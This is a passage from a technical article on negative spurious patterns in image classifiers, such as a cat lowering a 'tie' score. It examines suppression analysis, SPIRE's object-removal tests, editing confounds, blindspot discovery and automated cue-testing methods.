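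The least activating patches had a statistically significant suppressing effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in ViT-B/16. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last of four blocks of layers and much weaker in the middle two. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mainly assemble features from what is present.

These counts show that suppression is normal in image classifiers, but they rest on a weak test for an encoded absence. The researchers searched a large collection for the patches that activated each channel least. A channel with both positive and negative connections will almost always have some input that lowers its activation, and that input needn't correspond to a nameable concept. When the researchers examined all eight of the least activating patches for two channels, they found several different concepts.

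Lower activation inside a network also doesn't necessarily change its answer. To test this, Hesse and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly and pasted eight patches around the border, chosen from those that least activated the most important channel. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that difference can't be attributed to suppression, because a patch showing part of another animal is also positive evidence for that animal. When the team kept every unit from becoming more active than in the original photograph, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore changed some answers, although this test used patches for only one channel and may understate the effect.

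### Why common explanation methods miss absences

Two popular ways to explain a classifier are attribution, which estimates each pixel's effect on the score, and feature visualisation, which finds or generates the inputs that activate a unit most. Attribution can mark a cat only if the photograph contains one. Even then, many methods report only the size of each pixel's effect and drop the sign, so a cat that lowers the score looks the same as a collar that raises it. Feature visualisation would produce collars without cats for the unit that subtracts cats from collars, and nothing in those pictures would suggest that cats matter.

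Hesse and colleagues change each method slightly. Their non-target attribution explains the score for one class on images of other classes. To find what lowers the "tie" score, a researcher would compute attributions for that score on photographs without ties, including photographs of cats, and look for regions with negative values. For feature visualisation, they search for inputs that minimise a unit's activation. They measure the activation before ReLU, because after ReLU it would be zero both when a cat strongly suppresses the unit and when nothing activates it.

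In the green-pixel network, ordinary attribution for class 2 on an image without green marked the red and blue pixels, which supplied the activation, but did not reveal that green mattered. On an image with a green pixel, attribution for class 2 marked that pixel as strongly negative. Hesse and colleagues also tried an existing method that swaps pieces between two images until the answer changes. This method correctly identified the green pixel, but couldn't show whether the network used its presence, its absence or both.

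Non-target attribution takes a lot of computation because the number of maps grows with the number of classes. For ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues reduced the computation by first finding the ten least activating patches for each channel and then computing attributions only on the photographs those patches came from. Negative attribution averaged 178 in those photographs and 112 in randomly chosen ones. The high figure for random photographs may reflect noise in the method as well as real suppression. The team accepts that a negative value doesn't prove that a unit encodes an absence, and recommends combining the two methods.

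Researchers had already tried to explain classifiers by missing features. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means a finding whose absence supports a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Their method searches for the smallest addition to an image that would change a network's answer. For a handwritten 3, it found a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the 3 into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual, a changed input that gets a different answer.

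Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives from features that are present and count against the answer. A negative spurious pattern can involve both. In a photograph of a tie without a cat, the missing cat is a pertinent negative if adding one would change the answer from yes to no. In a photograph of a tie with a cat, the cat is present and counts against "tie". But using the method requires specifying what an absence looks like. A black pixel means no ink in the digit images, but in a photograph it may belong to a shoe or a night sky, and Hesse and colleagues point out that a network may be responding to the black itself.

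Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, use logical formulas to describe units, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They took the 0.5% of image positions where a unit was most active and searched for the combination of labelled concepts that best matched those positions. In a random sample of 128 units, they judged 88 to have a coherent meaning, and 10 of those 88 had a formula of the form "one thing AND NOT another".

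The NOT in these formulas means only that the unit's strongest activations don't overlap with the concept. A unit that responds to muddy rivers would fit "water AND NOT blue" even if blue had no effect on it. Hesse and colleagues checked this by pasting patches of the negated concepts into images. Average activation in VGG19 was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with these patches, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both, so the negated concepts barely suppressed activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extended the formulas to lower ranges of activation. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaced the human labels with ones from a model. Both still match formulas to where a unit is active, which can't establish what lowers its activity.

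Another kind of negation appears in DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the model's internal activity into 32,000 recurring patterns. Some of the patterns most useful for classification were active everywhere in an image except on the object being classified. The paper calls these learned negations, but they don't encode the object's absence. If a rabbit is removed from the picture, the pattern marking its surroundings disappears, whereas a unit that encodes the absence of rabbits would become more active.

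### Useful absences and spurious ones

Many of the absences that Hesse and colleagues found in ResNet-50 appear useful. Channels that responded to features of one class were often suppressed by features of a similar class. For example, a channel important for recognising Border collies became less active when it received patches of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. If part of a Border collie is hidden, such as its snout, the absence of Leonberger features can still support the right answer. The team illustrated each channel with the clearest three of eight patches, which makes the channels look tidier than they are.

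A Leonberger's snout is real evidence against "Border collie", whereas a cat is at most a weak hint that the image contains no tie. In the network, a negative connection from a unit that detects snouts works the same way as one from a unit that detects cats, and both of Hesse and colleagues' methods would show them as the same kind of suppression. In their experiment with skin lesions, the missing concept was a coloured patch unrelated to the disease.

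Even when a feature's absence is useful evidence for a class, the classifier can be misled if the feature appears on a different object. A spaniel's snout shows that the spaniel isn't a setter, but there may be a setter next to it. The patches in the ImageNet test were in a corner, usually away from the main object, and they still lowered the channel's average activation. A spaniel at the edge of a photograph could therefore lower the score for a setter in the middle. ImageNet gives each photograph a single correct label, so its training labels do little to correct this. In COCO, where a photograph can have many correct labels, the same suppression would make the classifier miss a clearly visible object.

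## Finding patterns by removing objects from images

If a cat lowers a classifier's score for "tie", hiding the cat in a photograph of a tie should raise that score. Plumb and colleagues use comparisons like this to find spurious patterns in a method they call SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair). The first half of the method finds the patterns using only the classifier's outputs, without examining the units inside the network. The second half retrains the classifier.

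### How SPIRE tests a pair of objects

SPIRE depends on the outlines that COCO's workers traced around each object. For a chosen target and cue, the test has four steps:

1. Collect the photographs that contain both objects.
2. In a copy of each photograph, cover the cue with a grey box just large enough to enclose it, but leave any part of the target inside the box visible.
3. Run the classifier on the original and the copy, and record whether its yes-or-no answer about the target changed.
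4. Divide the number of changes by the number of photographs.

The researchers repeat this for every pair of objects and rank the pairs by the result. A person then decides which of the top pairs are spurious, since relying on another object is sometimes reasonable.

Removing the people from photographs of people with rackets changed the classifier's prediction in 63% of cases. The racket was still visible in every edited copy, so a classifier that relied only on rackets would have made the same prediction.

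Plumb and colleagues prefer this single percentage to attribution maps, which someone has to inspect one photograph at a time. The maps can also mislead. In one example, it appeared from the map that the classifier wasn't using the person. But the classifier stopped detecting the racket when the team covered the person, and it still predicted a racket when they covered the racket instead.

### The search through COCO

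The team ran the test on a ResNet-18 network they had trained to detect the 80 COCO categories. Of the 6,320 possible ordered pairs of a target and a cue, about 2,700 had at least 25 training photographs showing both objects. In 29 of these pairs, or about 1%, covering the cue changed the answer at least 40% of the time. The 29 included tie and cat, tie and person, frisbee and dog, and fork and dining table.

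The paper lists nine of the 29 pairs, and only one of them, tie and cat, has a clearly negative correlation. Dog and sheep are positively correlated, although Plumb and colleagues describe them as usually separate. Most photographs of dogs do lack sheep, but the bias for this pair is 1.05, so sheep are about twice as common in photographs of dogs as in photographs generally.

Grey boxes are unusual in photographs, so one might confuse a classifier whatever it covers. To check this, the team looked at all the pairs and found that covering an object changed a mean of 10.0% and a median of 7.7% of answers. They conclude that grey boxes alone are unlikely to explain changes of 40% or more.

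That reasoning works better for the average pair than for any particular one. A cat that fills half the picture needs a much larger box than a distant bird. If the cat is wearing the tie, the box also leaves the tie on a grey background, with no collar or body around it. Boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same photographs would be a fairer comparison.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If the true rate for a pair were 10%, a sample of 25 independent photographs would show a rate of at least 40% less than once in 10,000 tries. A pair with a true rate of 20% would reach 40% in nearly 2% of samples, so a few of the 29 pairs may be weaker than measured.

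The second check used unedited photographs, in which the recall and hallucination gaps for the 29 pairs generally had the same sign as the bias. Grey boxes can't affect this result, but other differences between the photographs can. For example, the classifier may find fewer ties in photographs with cats because those photographs contain fewer people. Covering the cat avoids that problem, as long as the box doesn't also hide a person.

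### Finding the direction of the effect

SPIRE's percentage counts changes in both directions, so finding the sign of the effect requires the correlation in the training photographs, the two gaps, or a record of which way each answer changed. The correlation is the least reliable of the three because a classifier doesn't always follow it. The record is the most direct, and it takes no extra work because the test already produces both answers.

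For rackets, the published figures are enough to work out the direction. The classifier gives the right answer for 86.6% of rackets that appear with people, so it misses 13.4%. If its accuracy was about the same on the photographs used for the test, correcting every miss by covering the people would account for only 13.4 of the 63 points. At least about 50 points must then come from rackets that the classifier found at first and missed after the edit, as expected with a positive pattern.

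By the same arithmetic, the 40% cut-off is harder for negative patterns to reach when the classifier finds most of the targets. Covering a positive cue turns correct answers into misses, so the rate of change can't exceed the share of targets that the classifier finds. For a negative cue, the limit is the share that it misses, because covering the cue turns misses into correct answers. If a classifier finds 85% of the targets that appear with a cue, a purely positive pattern could produce a rate of up to 85%, but a purely negative one could produce at most 15%. A negative pattern can reach 40% only if the classifier misses at least 40% of the targets that appear with the cue.

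A negative cue can lower the target's score in every photograph and still rank near the bottom of the list, because most of the scores stay above the threshold. Recording changes in the score as well as the answer would reveal these cases.

### How few photographs show a tie and a cat

The test also needs photographs that contain both objects, and negatively correlated objects seldom appear together. The number to expect is

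photographs with both = all photographs × P(target) × P(cue) × (1 + bias)

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports 82,081 training images in COCO's 2014 release. With ties in 3% of images, cats in 4% and a bias of −0.66, about 33 images should contain both a tie and a cat. The published shares are rounded, so the count could be between about 24 and 44, and it would be proportionally higher in a larger release. For 33 photographs, a rate of 40% means about 13 answers changed, and the standard error is about nine percentage points.

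The pair barely qualified for the search. If ties and cats appeared independently, about 98 photographs would contain both. The pair's bias was −0.66. If it had been below −0.75, fewer than 25 photographs would have contained both, and the researchers would not have tested the pair. They could never test two objects that don't appear together, although a classifier might have learned that one rules out the other.

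The limit is stricter for rarer objects. Two objects that each appear in 1% of photographs would appear together by chance in about eight. To reach the minimum of 25, they would have to appear together three times as often as chance, which is a strong positive correlation. The minimum makes each estimate more reliable, but it removes most negative pairs before the test begins.

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem: SPIRE may be less effective for negative patterns because so few photographs are likely to contain both objects. They suggest that later work could start from other groups of photographs or make other edits.

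### Pasting the cue in

One such edit adds a cat to a photograph that has a tie and no cat. If the classifier treats a cat as evidence against a tie, it should then miss some ties that it had correctly detected. The table lists the edits that change only the cat, with the number of training photographs available for each. The estimates use the same shares as before.

| Starting photograph | Edit | Available photographs | Change if the cat counts against the tie |
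|---|---|---|---|
| Tie and cat | Cover the cat | About 33 | No to yes |
| Tie without cat | Paste in a cat | About 2,400 | Yes to no |
| Cat without tie | Cover the cat | About 3,200 | No to yes (a new false alarm) |
| Neither | Paste in a cat | About 76,000 | Yes to no (a false alarm disappears) |

Pasting makes about 70 times as many photographs of ties usable, and it works for objects that never appear together. It also suits a classifier that is good at finding the target, because the cue could make any of its correct answers wrong. There are even more photographs without a tie, but the classifier's answer will change for few of them because most have tie scores far below the threshold.

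Plumb and colleagues pasted objects into images as an extra check on the small classifiers they had trained with controlled correlations, not to search for patterns in the full COCO classifier. They cut each object out of another photograph along its outline and placed it where it didn't cover the target. The classifiers' answers became less stable as the training correlation grew stronger, whether it was positive or negative. This suggests that pasting can detect negative patterns, at least between objects common enough for such an experiment.

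They give this check less weight than accuracy on real photographs because its results depend on how the researcher edits the image. For example, a tabby on a sofa may affect the score differently from a white kitten on someone's shoulder.

### What else an edit changes

Covering and pasting both change more than the object in question. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), blanking out a small part of an example photograph caused convolutional networks, the type that Plumb and colleagues tested, to misclassify it, whichever part was hidden. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask rather than to what remained visible.

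Other fillings have their own problems. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested how well ten networks could find pictures of the same object after the researchers had hidden its surroundings. Filling the hidden area with black instead of grey hardly changed the networks' ranking. When the filling was a blurred version of the original surroundings, two of the strongest networks kept 9 to 12 percentage points more of their performance. That advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout, so the blur had preserved some of the context. A blurred cat might also look enough like a cat to lower the tie score, and the test would then underestimate the cat's effect.

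Inpainting fills the gap with a plausible background that a second model generates. This avoids the grey box, but the result depends on what that model tends to put there. If a cat is lying across a man's chest, an inpainting model might replace it with a shirt front, or even more of a tie, and the score would rise because of what the model added. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) raises this concern about its own edited scenes and adds that a generative editor may change things outside the marked area. The researchers rebuilt all 1,306 scenes with a very different inpainting model, and their main result still held.

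Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used a control that suits any removal test. They flipped the outline of the removed object from left to right and inpainted that area instead, so the edit had the same size and shape but left the object in place. In their examples, the model's output barely changed after this control edit but changed a great deal when the object was removed.

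For pasted objects, the matching control is a different object of the same size in the same place. The random patches in Hesse and colleagues' ImageNet experiments served as this control. Without one, pasting can make a positive pattern look like a negative one. If the pasted cat hides a man's face, the tie score may fall because the classifier was using the man as evidence for a tie. SPIRE's rules prevent the cat from covering the tie, but they allow it to cover the man.

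For ties and cats, these side effects probably make covering understate a negative pattern and pasting overstate it. A box that hides a cat often hides part of the person holding it, which lowers the tie score and partly cancels any rise from removing the cat. A pasted cat may hide a person too, which adds to any fall that the cat itself causes. If both tests show that the cat lowers the score, the evidence is much stronger than either result alone.

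### Was SPIRE the first to find negative patterns?

Plumb and colleagues describe SPIRE as the first method to identify negative spurious patterns. They say earlier work, including papers by Singh and colleagues and Shetty and colleagues, found only positive ones. The formulas in those papers largely support this claim for image classifiers, but results for other tasks complicate it.

Singh and colleagues compare a classifier's scores on two sets of unedited photographs:

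ratio = average target score with the cue / average target score without the cue

Both averages use only photographs that contain the target. The paper calls this ratio "bias", but it describes the classifier's scores, whereas the bias in SPIRE describes the dataset. A ratio above 1 suggests that the cue raises the score, and a ratio below 1 suggests that the cue lowers it. In the invented tie formula from earlier, a tie scores 0.73 with a person and 0.27 alone, so the ratio for people is 2.7. A tie with a person and a cat scores 0.27, compared with 0.73 without the cat, so the ratio for cats is 0.37.

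The ratio can therefore show a negative effect, but the next step discards such effects. For each target, Singh and colleagues consider only objects that appear in at least 10% to 20% of the target's photographs and keep the one with the highest ratio. They then select the 20 targets with the highest ratios overall. Cats appear in about 1.4% of photographs with ties, so they fail the first condition. Even without that condition, the procedure would choose people over cats because their ratio is higher. The procedure suits its purpose of finding objects that a classifier misses without their usual companions, but it can't return the pair of tie and cat.

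Choosing the lowest ratio and dropping the frequency condition would turn this into a search for negative patterns. The search would still depend on a few dozen photographs that differ in many ways besides the cat. Small groups already cause difficulty for positive pairs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method and found that the test set had 984 photographs of skis with a person and 9 without. Of the 20 categories they found most affected, 18 matched the original list for COCO-Stuff and 10 matched for a collection of clothing photographs. They expected some variation because the ratio depends on the particular trained classifier.

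Shetty and colleagues also edited photographs, but their test was narrower than SPIRE's. They inpainted one object at a time and compared the target's score in copies that lacked the target with its score in copies that kept the target but lacked some other object. A sound classifier should give the copies containing the target the higher score. In one photograph, however, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the keyboard present but the monitors removed.

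The strict version of their measure counts a failure when any copy with the target scores lower than the copy without it. This happened in 34% of cases. For computer mice it happened in more than 90%, although the classifier's average precision for mice was 0.88 out of 1. The milder version uses the average score of all copies with the target, and its failure rate was 24%.

Neither version can detect a negative cue by removing it, as the invented formula shows. The sum before the sigmoid is −1 for a photograph of a tie, a person and a cat. Removing the person lowers the sum to −3, removing the tie lowers it to −4, and removing the cat raises it to 1. The strict version uses the lowest sum among the copies that keep the tie, which is −3, so removing the cat has no effect on the result. The milder version averages −3 and 1 to get −1. The copy without the cat raises this average, so a classifier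 that relies on cats looks more robust than it would if that copy were left out.

The same paper also tested semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The team measured how well the predicted region for one object matched the correct region before and after they removed another object. Their main measure counts large changes in either direction. For example, removing cars caused such a change for sidewalks in 22% of cases. But an appendix reports whether the match improved or worsened on average, and for a few pairs it improved. Removing a lamp helped the model label a ceiling light, and removing an armchair helped it label chairs and sofas.

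These results, published before SPIRE, show one named object interfering with the recognition of another. Shetty and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity that disappears when the interfering object is removed. A lamp resembles a ceiling light, and in segmentation the labels compete for each pixel, so the effect may come from confusion between similar things. A cat doesn't resemble a tie, and the COCO classifier scores the two separately, so SPIRE's result is a clearer case of a learned negative pattern.

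### Objects that make other objects disappear

Experiments had also shown that pasting an object into an image can disrupt the detection of other objects. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of a COCO photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. At some positions, an object detector stopped reporting a cup or a book, and at one position it relabelled a chair as a couch. Some of the affected objects didn't overlap with the elephant.

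The team then pasted objects into 29 photographs at positions five pixels apart. They compared the detections before and after, and counted a position as affected if matching boxes with the same label overlapped by less than half on average. 20.6% of positions were affected, or 4.5% after the team discarded every position where the pasted object touched an original detection. Most of the disruption therefore came from hiding part of a detected object, but some of it happened when the pasted object was elsewhere in the image.

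Two findings count against the idea that a pasted elephant makes a model miss a cup because of a negative pattern, even though elephants and cups rarely appear in the same photograph. First, the effect depended heavily on the elephant's exact position, whereas a classifier that had learned "elephant, so no cup" should respond to the elephant almost anywhere. Second, similar errors occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in its own photograph, which added no unfamiliar combination of objects.

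Rosenfeld and colleagues offer several other explanations. Cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that real photographs lack. Unlike classifiers that give one answer for the whole photograph, detectors also discard any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, so a change in one detection can set off a chain of changes in others.

Their third explanation, feature interference, could also apply to classifiers. The network combines information from a wide area, so pixels from one object can affect its prediction about another. In one example, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label didn't change when the researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's box, but it became correct when they also blacked out the non-cat pixels inside the box. When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Such interference can occur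 without any correlation in the training data, so a single pasted cat that lowers a tie score doesn't prove that the classifier learned a rule about cats. It would be better evidence if the score fell consistently across many cats, positions and photographs, and fell more than it did with other pasted objects.

### Signed effects in newer methods

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) replaces COCO's fixed list of objects with a language model that names the objects in a photograph. A second model outlines each object, and a third removes it by inpainting. An object's effect is the predicted class's score before the edit minus its score afterwards. A negative effect means that the object was lowering the score.

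The raw number therefore has a sign, unlike SPIRE's percentage, but two later choices limit its use. One of the main summary measures sets every rise in the score to zero. The method also tracks only the class that the classifier predicted for the original photograph. If a cat causes the classifier to answer "cat" instead of "tie", removing the cat lowers the "cat" score, and the report lists the cat as support for the answer without recording that the "tie" score rose. Tracking the score of every label that is truly present would fix this.

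*Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) calculates the same difference to study how a cue's influence spreads through a network's layers. It keeps only the cues whose removal lowers the predicted class's score by at least a set amount, which excludes negative cues from the start. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator and language models to search for the description that raises a class's score the most. Searching for the description that lowers the score the most wouldn't reveal negative cues, because almost any picture without a tie already has a tie score near zero. The search would have to keep a tie in every picture and look for additions that lower the score.

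Păduraru and colleagues don't need scarce photographs, such as one of a tie with a cat, because they compare a label's weights with words, as described earlier. This works because the underlying model represents images and text in the same way. A close match between the weights and the word "cat" suggests that cats raise the label's score. To find negative cues, they rank words by how poorly they match the weights.

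With only two labels, the positive ranking for one label is the same as the negative ranking for the other. Let a and b be a word's match with the weights for the first and second labels. The word's score as a positive cue for the first label is a − min(a, b), and its score as a negative cue for the second is −b − min(−a, −b). Both equal a − b if a is larger than b, and zero otherwise. With 1,000 labels the two rankings can differ, but the main procedure returns only positive cues.

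Their image tests follow the same choice, since the firemen in the peafowl pictures came from a search for things that raise the score for "fire truck", not for things that lower the score for "peafowl". Because the generator draws each picture from scratch, the pictures have no grey boxes or cut edges, but those with firemen may also differ in the size and position of the bird. In a repeat test with 40 pictures from another generator, accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and every error was "fire truck". The effect also varied between networks trained on ImageNet. One version of ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl beside firemen in 30.1% of the original pictures, and a newer version recognised it in 80.1%.

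## Checking whether the missing object is the real cause

Researchers can cover a cat or paste one in to test a suspicion they already have. Many studies instead start with the photographs a classifier gets wrong and look for something they have in common. Even if most of them lack people, the classifier may not need a person to recognise the object. Photographs without people may also show the object smaller or in an unusual place, and either could cause the misses.

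### How blindspot discovery groups the errors

The search for blindspots, or blindspot discovery, needs only the classifier and a set of labelled images, with no object outlines, edited copies or list of suspected cues. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues propose a method called PlaneSpot, which examines one target at a time:

1. Take the photographs that contain the target. For each one, record the activity in the network's last layer before classification and the classifier's confidence that the target is present.
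2. Compress each record of activity into a point on a two-dimensional map, so that photographs the network represents similarly lie close together. The tool for this, scvis, comes from biology, where researchers use it to sort cells into types.
3. Rescale the map so that each axis runs from 0 to 1, and add the confidence, multiplied by 0.025, as a third coordinate.
4. Divide the points into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. A standard statistical criterion sets the number of clouds.
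5. Rank the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

Someone then looks through the top clusters and names what the photographs in each one share. Because every photograph contains the target, the method can reveal misses but not false alarms. The ranking also favours large clusters. A cluster of 500 photographs with a 30% error rate scores 45, while a cluster of 30 that the classifier always gets wrong scores 30.

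The team tested PlaneSpot on classifiers they had trained to have known blindspots by mislabelling chosen groups of images. It found 88% of the blindspots in simple synthetic images, but only 48% in COCO photographs, even with a looser standard for what counted as found. In the synthetic tests, many of its failures came from merging several blindspots into one cluster. Someone looking at a merged cluster may give a single name to errors with different causes.

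### A group of similar photographs can still get the wrong name

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people describe these groups correctly. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 COCO photographs and asked them to describe where the classifier did badly. The researchers searched for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the classifier's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a sample of the whole class.

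By this standard, 49% of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups were correct, compared with 73% for a rival method, Domino, and 35% for random collections of errors. The difference between PlaneSpot and the random collections could have been due to chance. Descriptions that fitted more of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct. For three quarters of the two methods' groups, the three students who saw the group didn't all describe it the same way.

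These methods look for errors, so a description can fit the photographs they return and still be wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes a mild weakness look like a total failure, because every photograph in the group is misclassified.

The result also depends on how researchers find the new photographs. Across three methods of searching and comparing, the share of correct descriptions over all conditions ranged from 37% to 68%. The searches used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Johnson and colleagues note that CLIP often treats a phrase as an unordered collection of words. A search for "a tie without people" may therefore return pictures of people, so someone has to check each result by eye.

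### Tench, cups and baseball gloves

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues also used the two-dimensional map without the clustering step. They plotted a class's training photographs on it, coloured each point by the classifier's confidence, and looked for areas of low confidence. For several classes, earlier work had already attributed low confidence to a missing companion object.

The tench is a freshwater fish often photographed in the hands of the angler who caught it. Earlier researchers had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on those hands, which suggests a blindspot for tench without people. On the map, however, the classifier did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, and the low-confidence images showed tench underwater. The team checked this with new pictures from Google Images. The classifier recognised 40 of 40 tench held by people, 39 of 40 in nets and 35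 of 40 underwater.

The description "tench without people" was therefore too broad, since it includes the fish in nets. But the samples are small. If all three kinds of picture were equally easy, a difference as large as 40 against 35 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and one as large as 39 against 35 about 20%. The classifier may also still rely on hands to some extent. Nets, like hands, are associated with fishing, so a net could be another cue that makes up for the missing person.

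Singh and colleagues had listed cups as a class that depends on dining tables, and the map showed lower confidence for cups without them. These cups were in places such as bathrooms, bedrooms and sports stadiums. A cup in a stadium takes up less of the picture than one on a dining table, and may cover only a few pixels once the software has shrunk the photograph to the network's input size. The classifier may miss a stadium cup because there is no table or because the cup is too small.

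Both explanations could be true, because a classifier may depend more on context when the object is tiny. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) studied networks that divide each picture into 196 squares. They removed one square at a time and measured how far confidence in the correct label fell. They divided the largest fall from removing a square outside the object's box by the largest fall from removing one inside it. For a network trained with labels, this ratio averaged 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 squares and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. After looking at several hundred pictures, the researchers concluded that networks often infer objects such as ping-pong balls from the rest of the scene.

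The ratio probably exaggerates the effect of size. A smaller box leaves more squares outside it, so the largest fall among them tends to be bigger by chance. When Kang and colleagues compared average falls instead of the largest ones, the pattern reversed, with 0.37 for the small boxes and 0.64 for the large ones.

COCO's outlines give the size of each cup, which allows a more direct test. A researcher could compare cups of the same size with and without a table. If the difference in accuracy disappears, size was the cause. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding groups of errors, adds the condition that errors should increase steadily as images match the suspected cause more strongly. If size matters, accuracy should fall steadily as cups get smaller, both with and without tables.

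For baseball gloves, the map confirmed that confidence was lower when no people were present. But confidence was also low for gloves with people away from a baseball field, and for black-and-white pictures of baseball teams. A glove on a shelf has no player or field around it, so its low score doesn't show which of them the classifier depends on. A missing field doesn't fully explain the low scores either, because confidence was also reduced for neighbouring photographs on the map, almost all of which showed a field. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports a similar result for five datasets, in which several patterns with different error rates coexisted and a single overall map did not represent them.

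Overlapping labels can also make a missing object look important. An ImageNet classifier gave "library" a lower score when a picture showed a single bookshelf with no people. That could be a missing-cue failure, but ImageNet also has a "bookcase" label, and the classifier may have scored that label higher.

### Why missing objects are hard to group

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar found that their COCO classifier relied on people and dogs to detect frisbees. People appear in 83% of the photographs with frisbees and dogs in 24%, so at most about 17% have neither. The classifier had low confidence on frisbee photographs without people or dogs, but on the map these looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster, so a method that fits bell-shaped clouds to the data would probably not return them as a group.

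One likely reason is that a missing object doesn't make photographs look alike. Photographs of a frisbee on a shop shelf and a frisbee on a roof both lack a dog and a person, but they may have little else in common. Consistent with this, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues had to combine several separate groups on the map to arrive at "ties without people" and "cups without dining tables". The photographs of ties with cats, which share a visible object besides the tie, formed a group of their own.

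Blindspot discovery may find the misses caused by a negative pattern more easily than missing-cue failures, provided there are enough of those misses. SPIRE's removal test finds missing-cue failures more easily, because few photographs show both objects of a negative pair.

### A missing person or a present cat

Because the ties with cats also lacked people, a list of errors can't show whether the cat or the missing person caused the misses. Suppose a classifier misses a tie whenever there is no person or there is a cat. Someone could describe the same set of missed photographs either as "ties without people" plus "ties with a person and a cat", or as "ties with cats" plus "ties with neither a cat nor a person".

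Separating the causes requires photographs of a clearly visible tie with a person, with a cat, with both, and with neither. The table gives the tie score that each explanation predicts. The photograph counts are estimates for COCO's 2014 training images, based on the published shares and the assumption that no photograph with both a tie and a cat includes a person.

| Photograph of a tie | Estimated number | Only the missing person matters | Only the cat matters | Both matter |
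|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no cat | 2,300 | High | High | High |
| Person and cat | Close to 0 | High | Low | Reduced |
| No person, no cat | 90 | Low | High | Reduced |
| Cat, no person | 33 | Low | Low | Lowest |

Comparing ties on cats with ties on people uses only the first and last rows, and all three explanations predict the same fall between those rows. Only the two middle rows can distinguish the explanations, and one of them is nearly empty.

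The estimates also suggest that the absence of a person deserves more attention as a cause. About 123 training photographs would show a tie without a person, and 33 of those, or 27%, would include a cat. Among all photographs without people, at most about 9% can include a cat, because cats appear in only 4% of COCO. In photographs without people, a cat would therefore make a tie more likely, so the training data would not support treating a cat as evidence against a tie. This would hold even if half of the photographs with a tie and a cat also contained a person.

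The published results make a negative pattern between ties and cats in the full COCO classifier plausible but don't prove it. SPIRE's percentage for the pair doesn't give the direction of the effect, and the absence of a person could also explain any lower accuracy on ties with cats. The small classifiers that Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar trained with controlled correlations provide firmer evidence for negative patterns in general.

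A researcher could fill the empty row with new photographs of people in ties holding cats, or with existing portraits that have cats pasted in. Pasting needs the precautions described earlier. It would also help to keep the tie the same, because a cat's tie may be smaller than a man's or look more like a ribbon, which could lower the score by itself.

With all four groups, the researcher can measure the cat's effect with and without a person present. These comparisons should use the classifier's output before the sigmoid function. In the invented tie formula from earlier, a cat always subtracts 2 from the sum, but the final score falls by 0.46 when there is a person and by 0.22 when there isn't. If the researcher compared final scores, the cat would wrongly appear to matter more beside a person.

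The groups also need to be fairly large if the researcher counts only right and wrong answers. With 40 photographs in each group and accuracy near 50%, the average effect of the cat has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and the difference between the two cat effects has a standard error of about 16 points. The researcher could therefore detect a strong overall effect, but probably not whether it depends on the person.

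### Automating the test

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a program that proposes and tests such explanations without human help. A language model suggests a cue, and an image generator makes pictures of the target with and without it. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, the language model revises its explanation. In one case, its first explanation was that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. Tests on the new pictures didn't support this, so it changed the explanation to a child interacting with the bear.

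Li and colleagues tested the program on 130 artificial classifiers that lower the target's score when a chosen cue is missing. They made ten more with two cues each. Five of these gave a high score only when both cues were present (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), and the program found both cues in four of the five. The other five needed only one of the two cues, and the program found both cues in just one of these classifiers. Li and colleagues suspect that the program stops searching once it has found one cue that works.

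Frisbees may resemble the harder case, if either a dog or a person is enough for a high score. If a program had already identified people as a cause, the scores would be high in pictures with people and mostly low in pictures without them, so little in the scores would prompt it to test dogs.

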